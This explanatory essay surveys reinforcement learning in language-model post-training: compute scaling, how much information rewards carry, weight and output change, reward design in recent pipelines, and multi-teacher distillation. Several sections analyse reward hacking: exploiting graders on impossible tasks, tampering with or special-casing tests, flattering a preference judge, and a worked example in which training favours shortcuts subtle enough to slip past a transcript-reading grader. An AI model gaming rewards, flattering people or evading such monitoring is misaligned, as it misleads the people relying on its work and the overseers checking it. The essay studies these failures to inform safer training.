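The reasoning model o3 predicts text almost exactly as well as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than either, but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the public index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so the gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals almost a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Anthropic's three Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, gaining 10.5 points at constant loss.

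It is less clear how much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. The models may also differ in mid-training and in the demonstrations they were trained on. Also, o1 and o3 reason at length before answering, so part of their advantage comes from extra computation each time someone uses them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes "much of the gain" between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

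Pachocki thinks the various methods for building AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. Kaplan's figures are consistent with this view, since reweighting alone might account for the 22 points. But the figures show that pretraining loss is not enough to predict what a finished model can do. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push labs toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, where flaws in the training environments can do more damage.

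Pretraining has kept improving even as its share of compute has shrunk. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's published figures, excluding its unreleased internal model. It finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year. Better methods seem to explain much of the recent progress at Anthropic. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan considers algorithmic improvements the dominant source of growth in capability, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A training stage's share of compute is therefore a poor measure of how much it contributes to a model's capability.

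### How quickly the returns diminish

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning makes poor use of additional compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and replies to it. Ord starts from two graphs of scores on the AIME mathematics contest, which OpenAI published with o1. One graph varies the amount of reinforcement learning and the other varies the amount of inference (the compute the model uses to answer), each over a roughly hundredfold range.

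Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, which on a logarithmic axis means that the same gain in score requires the square of the increase in compute. Ord therefore concludes that it would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match 100 times more inference. Ord found broadly consistent results in later comparisons, from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5.

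The number is very sensitive to the slopes. The rise from 33% to 66% is slightly more than half of the rise from 20% to 80%, and using the exact figures gives

$$100^{60/33} \approx 4{,}300$$

instead of 10,000. Both are large, but rounding a slope has more than doubled the answer. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the graphs contain few points.

Epoch AI's more important objection is that the slope can change with the training recipe. It cites a study in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks, although at much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's later methods doubled the slope, the required increase in compute would fall from 10,000-fold to about 100-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to economize at first, when reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost, and it has since put much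 of its effort into new kinds of tasks, which a mathematics score doesn't measure.

Ord also claims that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so getting its benefits adds to the cost of every query. Epoch AI accepts much of this but replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath benchmark, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After accounting for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months.

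Beam suggests that developers have some choice over whether reinforcement learning leads to long outputs. Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's chief technology officer, told Marshall that a model under a naively applied token penalty learns not to solve the task, because giving up saves more tokens than working efficiently. He said that with enough reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve the task and be brief. Some of Beam's compute therefore went into changing how the model works, and a benchmark score only partly measures that change.

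Recent reports of steady returns are consistent with Ord. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, capabilities kept improving as compute increased, with no sign of a plateau, and *MAI-Thinking-1* describes long, log-linear improvement. Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in compute produces about the same gain, so progress continues, but each further gain of that size takes ten times as much compute as the last.

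A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute used to add much less to a model's total training compute than it does now. When reinforcement learning uses 5% as much compute as pretraining, as in R1, the increase raises the total by about 43%. When it uses 1.7 times as much, as in Beam, the same increase multiplies the total by nearly seven.

If the early steps in scaling up reinforcement learning produced most of the gains, each lab should show a burst of progress around the time it took them. Epoch AI finds that frontier models' gains on a capabilities index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2026) breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025, and neither company shows a second doubling. nostalgebraist suspects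 that both sped up because they moved to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with AI research. The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation, but data from two companies on a noisy index can't rule out the other one.

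## How much information rewards carry and how far they move the model

If each of the 100 million rollouts in Beam's reinforcement-learning run were graded pass or fail, the verdicts would fit in 12.5 megabytes. That limits how much new content rewards can add to a model, but it limits changes in disposition much less, because selecting a character the model can already simulate may take only about ten bits. Measurements of trained models are harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model's outputs close to what they were before, but the well-known finding that it leaves most weights unchanged is due in large part to rounding.

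### Bits per rollout

A pass-or-fail verdict carries information only to the extent that it was unpredictable. If a fraction $p$ of attempts pass, the average number of bits in one verdict is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p \;-\; (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail verdict carries an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. At 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens about once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries about 0.014 bits. Microsoft's rule of keeping only problems with pass rates between 10% and 80% therefore also keeps the average for each problem above 0.46 bits.

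For 100 million rollouts, the total is at most 100 million bits, which is the 12.5 megabytes above. At a constant pass rate of 1%, the total would be about 1 megabyte.

Toby Ord compares this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16 bits, but it carries far less once a model predicts text well, and Ord estimates roughly 3 bits for most of pretraining. At that rate, Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens carried about 71 trillion bits, or 9 terabytes, some 700,000 times as much as the rewards. The 3-bit figure is rough. Ord checks it against GPT-4, whose weights could store about 3 bits per training token, but storage capacity doesn't show how much the model learned. Even at 1 bit per token, pretraining would have carried over 200,000 times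 as much information as the rewards.

The gap per unit of computation grows with the length of the rollouts. A one-bit reward provides 0.0001 bits per token over a 10,000-token rollout, but only 0.000001 over a million-token agent task. Ord adds that these are upper limits, so they don't measure how much a model learns from pretraining or reinforcement learning. Partial credit could raise the limit for rewards. A 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits of information, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

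The one-bit limit also applies only to the reward. When a model solves a mathematics problem, it writes the whole rollout itself, but an agent reads files, error messages and search results. If the agent copies a fact from a search result into its reasoning and then passes the task, the update makes the model more likely to state that fact again. Long agentic runs could therefore teach a model somewhat more than the number of pass-or-fail rewards suggests.

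### How few parameters can hold the result

If rewards carry so little, a small number of adjustable parameters should be able to store whatever they teach. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tests this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

$B$ is a tall, thin matrix, $A$ is a short, wide one, and γ is a constant. The rank is the number of columns in $B$. At rank 1, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters.

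Thinking Machines trained this model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. In a larger test on Qwen3-8B-Base, adapters of different ranks and full training followed nearly identical learning curves, and models trained either way began to backtrack and check their own work. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. Thinking Machines predicts that an adapter could also reproduce R1-Zero, whose 5.3 million rollouts carried rewards of at most 5.3 million bits.

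Much smaller adapters also work. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fixed random matrices to spread 13 trainable numbers across a whole network. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while supervised training of the same numbers reached only 83%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so training chose one of at most $2^{208}$ possible adjustments to the existing model.

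Part of that gain is probably shallow. The same untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K under the test setup Morris and colleagues use for a second experiment, so the 76% may partly reflect the prompting and grading in the first setup. The second experiment, which trains on harder problems, is better evidence. Training only 13 parameters raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

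Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance toward longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to perform as well, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The result may not extend to subjects other than mathematics, or to skills that a model is further from having.

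### Creating content and selecting a character

How much a given number of bits can change depends on what the model already contains. Memorizing 10,000 random ten-digit phone numbers takes about 332,000 bits, slightly more than all the rewards in the Llama experiment could supply. Choosing one character out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

Selecting a character with a prior probability of one in a billion takes about 30 bits. (This is the 20.7 from the earlier threshold for reward to overcome the prior, converted from natural logarithms to base 2.) So few bits are enough because they only have to identify the character, whose vocabulary, knowledge and way of reacting to many situations are already in the weights.

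This kind of selection can be quick. Suppose one of the 1,000 characters passes 60% of tasks, the rest pass 40%, and each round trains the model to imitate the rollouts that passed. The odds of the better character then grow by a factor of 1.5 per round. They are even after 17 rounds and nearly 1,000 to one after 34, provided each round has enough rollouts for a one-in-a-thousand character to appear.

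If all 1,000 characters pass equally often, the pass/fail results may still carry plenty of information about how to fix bugs, but none about which character should fix them. Counting bits therefore shows that rewards could change a model's character, but predicting whether they will requires knowing how reward correlates with character.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic similarly describe post-training as evidence about which character the assistant is, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Training still has to teach anything that no character in ordinary text knows, such as the syntax a particular company uses for tool calls.

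Some changes of character may require especially little information. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* discusses the idea that once a text has specified a character, specifying its opposite takes little extra information. In its example, Bob claims to hate croissants but may secretly be loyal to them, and the two versions of Bob differ only in that hidden fact. This is an argument about description length, not a measurement of how easily reward turns one character into the other.

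*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, argues that safe behavior would require impractically many bits. It considers a designer who has to convey a true objective to an agent through a limited message, and uses mutual information to measure how much the agent's proxy objective reveals about the true one. The two positions are compatible if they start from different priors. Conveying everything people care about to a system that knows nothing of it would take a very long message, while ten bits may be enough if the pretrained model already simulates someone with acceptable aims. But a character that behaves well only on the training tasks would earn the same rewards as one with acceptable aims, so no number of bits about those tasks can distinguish them.

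The low information content of rewards also raises the question of why reinforcement learning works so well. Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow tasks in great depth but without breadth, so models should improve most on what their developers chose to train. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives a related answer. Most of the bits in pretraining concern details such as the exact wording of a sentence, whereas every bit of reward concerns success at the task. According to the essay, reward could not teach a language from scratch, but mid-training can reduce the number of bits that reinforcement learning still has to supply.

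Both accounts are more convincing for skills than for dispositions. Learning one kind of programming may help a model little with chemistry, but its dispositions can affect its answers on every subject, so a few bits of information that change them could have broad effects.

### How many weights change

One way to measure how far training moves a model is to compare its weights before and after. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for published models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged (86% in R1-Zero), while supervised fine-tuning typically left 6–15% unchanged. The reinforcement learning results include preference methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

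Repeating two training runs while updating only the weights that had changed the first time produced almost the same models, with slightly better test scores. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices. The changes had almost full rank, unlike those of a LoRA adapter, although an adapter can perform as well. How many weights changed depended more on the kind of training data than on the algorithm. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers left 91% of one model's weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own outputs left only about 7% unchanged.

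But whether a weight counts as unchanged depends on the number format. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few digits of precision. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost in rounding. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes, which takes roughly 13 steps in the same direction at a typical learning rate of 0.000003. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically, but every weight changed.

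*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) remeasured recent models with a test designed for bfloat16 and found a much wider range.

| Model | Training | Weights unchanged | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | GRPO | 86% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| UloRL-A3B (30 billion parameters) | GRPO, mathematics | 92% | Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepCoder (1.5 billion) | GRPO, code | 46% | Zhu and colleagues |
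| ProRL v2 (1.5 billion) | over 3,000 steps, mixed tasks | 36% | Zhu and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | supervised | 3% | Zhu and colleagues |

The long ProRL run changed almost two thirds of the model's weights. Mukherjee and colleagues had suspected that the share of changed weights grows little after a certain amount of training, partly because 86% of R1-Zero's weights were unchanged after thousands of steps. But R1-Zero is several hundred times larger than the ProRL model, and larger models tend to show a smaller share of changed weights, so the two results may not conflict.

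Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, since small changes that kept the same direction would eventually add up, and that the pretrained model helps determine which weights change. Five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one group of weights, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The changes from reinforcement learning were also mostly outside the directions in which each weight matrix has its strongest effects, while those from supervised fine-tuning were concentrated in them. When the researchers rotated the matrices without changing the model's behavior, the effect on overlap disappeared, which supports their explanation.

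In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B before and after individual updates. In the agentic runs, an update changed on average 0.7% of the bfloat16 weights but 99.7% of the float32 weights from which the system computes them. In their GRPO run, the share that changed was 0.07% in an 8-bit format, 0.6% in bfloat16, 2.4% in another 16-bit format and 99.5% in float32. Because these four figures come from the same training, a percentage of changed weights is hard to interpret without knowing the number format.

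These are changes per update, not over a whole run. By the tenth update, about 72% of the weights that changed had changed before. The other 28% were changing for the first time, so the total number of changed weights was still growing, and a long agentic run could change far more than 1% of the weights.

### How far the outputs move

Changes in output are closer to what people mean by a change in the model. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which they ran with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up objects. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. For the language models, these were measured with benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense,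 truthfulness and coding. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses on these benchmarks.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured only on the new task. In an image-classification experiment small enough to run to completion, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

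Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and pushes down wrong answers, and either feature could explain why it moves outputs less than supervised fine-tuning does. In experiments that separated the two, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that pushed down wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The smaller change therefore comes from training on the model's own samples. This result also counts against part of the argument in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which holds that imitating a model's own successes works worse because it spreads the learning signal over every token. If the samples come from the current model, imitating the successes is itself a simple form of reinforcement learning.

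The name "RL's Razor" refers to a theorem: under certain conditions, with a pass-or-fail reward, policy-gradient training converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the start. That policy discards the failures and keeps the relative frequencies of the successes. If the model originally passed with probability $p$, the distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

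A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time can thus learn to solve it every time by moving only 2 bits, and one that solves it 1% of the time needs to move 6.6 bits. The theorem assumes that the set of possible policies has a convenient mathematical form, which isn't true of real networks. It also uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicts forgetting, although both directions predicted it well in the small experiment.

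*Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that GRPO moved models less and caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the link between movement and forgetting was weaker. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Sometimes a larger divergence came with less forgetting. It is fairly safe to conclude that training on a model's own outputs changes it relatively little, but KL divergence may not precisely measure what the model has lost.

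### Small distances and large changes in behavior

A small change in weights doesn't imply a small change in behavior. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice, leaving the original weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct frozen. The model then gave harmful answers to harmless questions from a standard test for broad misalignment. This was supervised fine-tuning, like the insecure-code experiments, but it shows that a change in very few directions can affect behavior outside the training topic.

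The same researchers saw no strong sign of the effect on a benchmark of openly harmful requests. At first the model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of good advice and to resist further corruption, but this largely disappeared when they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers. They conclude that the effect is very sensitive to surface features of the data. The adapter had a large scaling factor, so a change confined to a few directions was not necessarily small. Shenfeld and colleagues report that models sometimes forgot a good deal even though their weights had moved little.

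KL divergence can also be misleading, because it gives little weight to rare behavior. Suppose training raises the rate at which a model tampers with its tests from one rollout in a million to one in a hundred. The tampering is now 10,000 times as common, yet if nothing else changes, the trained model's divergence from the original is only about 0.12 bits per rollout. A harmless switch to always answering in a language the model used to choose once in a thousand times produces a divergence of about 10 bits. Tampering that appears only in situations not included in the measurement adds nothing to the measured divergence.

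## Outcome, rubric and preference rewards in real pipelines

Recent models rarely learn from outcome rewards alone. The same model may be rewarded for passing tests, meeting written criteria and giving answers that a judge prefers, and may then learn from specialist versions of itself with little or no further reward. These signals affect a model's character differently, and combining them makes it hard to tell how much of the finished model comes from outcome rewards.

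### Which rewards apply to which tasks

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes one of the newest complete training recipes. After supervised fine-tuning, the larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, goes through 120 steps of reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks at once. Depending on the task, either a verifier checks the result or a preference model judges the answer. NVIDIA then trains specialists, most of them from the resulting checkpoint, and merges them into one model.

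| Specialist | Main reward | Further adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | results of executable terminal, coding and search tasks | none described |
| Reasoning | correct answers in science and mathematics, passing tests in code | none described |
| Video | correct multiple-choice answers, accurate object tracking | penalties for malformed and long reasoning |
| Visual tool use | correct answers | penalty for duplicate or malformed tool calls |
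| Alignment | preference model's score | reward for abstaining when unsure, small length penalty |

A "checked" answer may have been checked by a language model rather than a program. For the reasoning specialist, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judges whether answers in mathematics and science are correct. The check is stricter for competitive programming, where the system compiles the code, runs it against the problem's tests and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

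The adjustments can matter more than they seem to. If the video specialist's reasoning lacks a matched pair of opening and closing markers, the rollout gets an advantage of −5 even when the answer is right. In a group of 16 rollouts, the usual GRPO formula can't produce an advantage below about −3.9, so a formatting error lowers the advantage more than any wrong answer could. The length penalty takes at most 5% off the reward for a correct answer, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify it. If all 16 rollouts are correct, half short and half very long, their advantages become +1 and −1, the same as if half the rollouts had been wrong.

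Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division of rewards. Coding agents get their reward from unit tests on more than 100,000 tasks. For web development, a vision model scores a recording of the finished page on both appearance and function. For helpfulness and safety, a judge model compares answers with detailed rubrics and reference answers. *Kimi K2* (2025) combines verifiable rewards with a rubric that the model applies to its own outputs, so the prior affects both what the model writes and how it grades.

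The order of training is less settled. In December 2025, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reported that training on all tasks simultaneously was more stable than training in stages, and less prone to reward hacking. Yet *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), published the following April, describes three stages: verifiable rewards, then software engineering by itself because its slow rollouts would have held up the other tasks, and finally preference training. By June, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) had moved to one mixed stage followed by merged specialists. When preference training comes last, it makes the final changes to how a model talks to people, which it doesn't do in a mixed stage.

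### Training environments and their quality

An environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task in it adds an instruction and a grader. In interviews for Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people what makes a good environment. The interviewees worked at frontier labs, newer AI labs and startups that build environments.

The interviewees consistently put robustness against reward hacking first, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A model might hack the reward by looking up a published solution instead of solving the task. One founder said making a grader robust takes many iterations.

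Several interviewees also wanted tasks to have a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks at 0%, because they may become learnable later, and dropping tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70%. A founder warned that a task with a 0% pass rate may be impossible, unless a second person has solved it without seeing the answer.

Impossible tasks pose a particular risk to a model's character. Every rollout that earns reward on them has exploited the grader, whereas on solvable tasks honest solutions usually earn reward too. If only one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds this way, it gets an advantage of about +3.9. A small number of impossible tasks could therefore push the model toward cheating much more than their share of the training set suggests.

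Keeping quality up while producing more tasks was the main bottleneck. One lab researcher complained of large numbers of buggy, useless website clones, and another said it was hard to make sure contractors don't just have a language model write the tasks. Prices were usually between $200 and $2,000 per task. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of compute on each task, so a bad one can waste more in compute than it cost to make.

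Lambert estimates that agentic reinforcement learning will use about a million environments by late 2026. At the prices interviewees gave, these would cost between $200 million and $2 billion if each environment had one task, which gives labs a strong reason to automate building them. Xiaomi's pipeline, for example, turns snapshots of code repositories into working environments and succeeds about 70% of the time.

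### How each kind of reward presses on character

An outcome reward depends on how a model works only when that affects the result. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* acknowledges that the final test result can wrongly reward or penalize a whole trajectory, and describes several corrections for its software-engineering specialist. Like Microsoft, NVIDIA hid each repository's later history. It also blocked commands that could download that history again, and gave negative advantages to tokens in malformed tool calls. It had already removed supervised fine-tuning demonstrations in which an agent repeated steps without making progress, left debugging code in the patch or edited files without ever running the tests. Much of the model's tidiness as a programmer may therefore come from these choices and not from the test results.

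A plain correct-or-incorrect reward directly encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can't do worse than abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.3 instead, a model with a chance $p$ of being right does better to answer only if $p > 0.3$. NVIDIA used a reward of this general kind for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, adjusting it during training, and carried the strategy over to Nemotron 3.5 Super. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Qwen3.5-122B both answer about 26% of questions correctly, but Nemotron scores 70 for avoiding made-up answers and Qwen scores 15.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so abstention training may explain only part of the gap.

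Outcome rewards can also target behavior that leaves evidence a program can check. Another NVIDIA specialist model trains on documents containing hidden malicious instructions, and a program checks whether the model made the tool call the attacker wanted.

Rubrics score manner explicitly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a common formula, in which a judge gives a verdict $v_j$ of 1 or 0 on each criterion and each criterion has a weight $w_j$, which may be negative:

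$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for correct advice, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and −4 for unfounded reassurance. An answer that does all three earns 4 of the 8 possible points, for a score of 0.5. The same answer without the reassurance scores 1. If the rubric's writers hadn't thought of the third criterion, both answers would have scored 1.

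*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that a rubric with only verifiable criteria is an ordinary verifiable reward. There is therefore no sharp boundary between rubric rewards and verifiable rewards, and many training sets probably contain both.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways rubrics can fail. The judge may wrongly decide that an answer meets a criterion, or it may apply the rubric correctly and still favor an answer that strong judges without the rubric consider worse. A better judge fixes only the first problem. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that post-training tolerates a good deal of judging error, but it doesn't examine which errors lead to which behavior. Random errors mostly add noise, but if certain kinds of answers reliably cause the judge to err in their favor, the model can learn to produce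 them.

Preference models judge an answer as a whole more than outcome or rubric rewards do. The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, describes preference tuning as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The reward favors whatever sways the judge. If someone asks for comments on a weak business plan and the judge tends to prefer the warmer of two replies, training makes the model warmer about weak business plans. Even a slight bias toward agreement in the judge can teach the model to flatter, because it applies across thousands of conversations.

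NVIDIA found that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the preference model, especially when the preference model was smaller than the model being trained. Having the preference model reason before judging helped, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA therefore built the preference model for Ultra from the 550-billion-parameter model itself. It compares two answers, using stated principles if necessary, and scores each one. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the preference reward compares every answer with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 and averages the scores on separate rubric items instead of using one overall score. This makes the reward more like a rubric, and probably makes it harder for an answer to score well through general appeal.

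### A mixed reward, worked through

Suppose a coding model can take a shortcut that raises its average outcome score by 0.4, say from 0.5 to 0.9. A second grader reads the transcript and subtracts 1 whenever it catches the shortcut, which happens 30% of the time. The shortcut's net gain is

$$0.4 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.1$$

Cheating still raises the model's expected reward, although the penalty is more than twice the gain. For a gain $g$, a penalty $P$ and a detection rate $d$, cheating lowers the expected reward only if $d > g/P$, which here means a detection rate above 40%. The table combines this with the earlier formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, with β = 0.1.

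| Detection rate | Net gain | Odds of the shortcut multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.4 | 55 |
| 30% | +0.1 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | −0.1 | 0.37 |
| 80% | −0.4 | 0.018 |

With a KL penalty as weak as R1-Zero's, even a much smaller net gain would be enough. Raising the penalty for getting caught can also deter the shortcut. At 30% detection, any penalty above 1.33 makes the shortcut a losing choice. But if the grader also flags some honest solutions, they are penalized too, so the deterrent depends on the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With a 10% false-alarm rate and a penalty of 1, the grader has to catch more than 50% of shortcuts.

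Average detection rates can be misleading. Suppose the shortcut has a blatant form, which the grader catches 80% of the time, and a subtle form, which it catches 10% of the time. If 90% of shortcuts are blatant before training, the grader catches 73% of all shortcuts, well above the threshold, and a developer who measured it then would judge it safe. But the subtle form has a net gain of 0.3. At β = 0.1, training makes the blatant form about 55 times rarer relative to honest work and the subtle form 20 times more common, so the overall detection rate falls to about 11%.

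### Many specialists, one student

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation is the method that merges NVIDIA's specialists. Lambert traces it to MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among its users. It works as follows:

1. Developers train separate specialists, or teachers, each in its own domain.
2. The student, often the checkpoint that the teachers started from, attempts a task.
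3. The teacher for that domain reads the attempt and computes how probable it would have found each token.
4. The update makes tokens more likely where the teacher gives them a higher probability than the student does, and less likely where it gives them a lower one.

In the most common version, each token's advantage is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

where both probabilities depend on everything before the token $y_t$. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.69. If the student gave 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.01, it is −3.0. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, while a test result would have given it one bit at the end.

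This makes the last stage short. The shared reinforcement-learning stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super used about a million rollouts (120 steps of 8,192). The two rounds of distillation took 70 steps and about 56,000 rollouts, at one rollout per prompt, to pass on what the teachers had learned from many more rollouts.

Results from *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* show that the transfer is good but uneven.

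| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9, by reinforcement learning | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2, by reinforcement learning | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7, by supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1, the student itself | 86.2 |

The student closed almost all of the gap in mathematics and coding, but only about a third of it in web research, possibly because supervised fine-tuning had moved the research teacher further from the student. *MOPD* (2026) found that distillation was stable when the teachers had the same origin as the student, but became unstable with a stronger mathematics teacher from outside, and one variant collapsed around step 18. Like outcome rewards, this method therefore seems to depend on where the student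 starts. The drop in creative writing shows that merging can also change a model's manner in areas where nobody was trying to improve it.

It is unclear whether such a student counts as "trained by outcomes". *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a student whose only objective at this stage is to match one of twelve teachers, so no test result affects it directly. MiMo-V2-Flash by default adds an outcome reward to the teacher's signal. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5, does the same so that no single teacher limits the student's performance, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). The teachers' own training also varies. DeepSeek trained its V4 specialists with both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, whereas the search teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from demonstrations and its chat teacher from a preference model.

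A habit can therefore spread to the student without earning it any reward. If outcome rewards have taught a coding specialist to special-case the tests, the student learns to give special-casing code higher probability in similar situations, whether or not its own attempt passes. Counting the student's outcome rewards would not reveal this.

Distillation might also make a model behave differently in different settings. *Micius-Flash* (2026) merges four teachers, and only the assigned teacher supervises each trajectory. Under such a scheme, the coding teacher shapes behavior in coding tasks and the chat teacher shapes behavior in conversation. The objective doesn't require the two to match, though shared weights may still make them more alike. NVIDIA partly guards against unwanted drift with a "self-anchor", a frozen copy of the student that acts as the teacher on tasks no specialist covers.

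### How trained outputs enter the next prior

Other developers besides Microsoft also train models on text that reinforcement learning has shaped. Barber and Denain's interviewees described labs using successful trajectories as examples in mid-training. For MiMo-V2-Flash, synthetic reasoning data made up about 5% of a 4-trillion-token mid-training stage, or roughly 200 billion tokens, and Xiaomi's own specialist models generated the responses for supervised fine-tuning. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 generated the reasoning demonstrations for Nemotron 3.5 Super. NVIDIA discarded reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens, so the model had already learned to reason at length before reinforcement learning began.

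Developers often keep only the transcripts that reach a correct answer. For one of Ultra's specialists, NVIDIA kept about 545,000 mathematical solutions that another model had judged correct. This is also outcome selection, but a different model made the attempts, and the new model is trained to imitate them.

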